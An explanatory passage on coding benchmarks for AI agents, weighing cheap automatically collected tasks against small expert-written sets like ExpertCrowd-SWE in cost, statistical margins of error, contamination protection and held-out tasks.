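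Collecting tasks automatically is far cheaper than having experts write them. In a trial described in *BenchMeUp* (2026), OpenAI's Codex produced 200 benchmark tasks at an average of seven cents and 14 minutes each, though six didn't come from a real source and some of the others may not have been usable. SWE-rebench V2 contains more than 32,000 tasks, and model fees came to six cents per finished task.

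Expert-made benchmarks are therefore small. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which makes agents keep building on their own earlier code, has 69 tasks. Each passed two rounds of expert review. Small sets give uncertain scores. Halving ExpertCrowd-SWE's margins of error would take about 400 tasks. Its true margins may be wider than the published ones, because tasks by the same author are likely to have similar strengths and faults.

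Expert-written tasks are much better at preventing models from recalling or looking up solutions. A model can't have memorized a solution that nobody published, and ExpertCrowd-SWE's containers have no internet access and hide later commits. Vrdoljak and colleagues compared the tasks with nearly 500,000 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates. Models may still know the projects, most of which are public.

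To keep this protection, Toptal released only 24 tasks and held out the other 76. Outsiders can inspect the 24, but a score based on them alone would have a margin of error of about ±10 points for the leading models. Outsiders also can't check whether the graders for the held-out tasks are fair. Ganhotra points to a more extreme case, the benchmark "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 without disclosing what the tasks were or how anyone had checked them.

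A set of 100 well-checked tasks with unpublished solutions is probably more useful for measuring the strongest models than thousands of doubtful tasks. Such a small set is much less suitable for training, which needs thousands of tasks, or for monthly updates. The solutions can also become public. Some ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks come from problems that are still open in the original projects, and a maintainer could publish a fix at any time. Toptal watches the projects for such changes.
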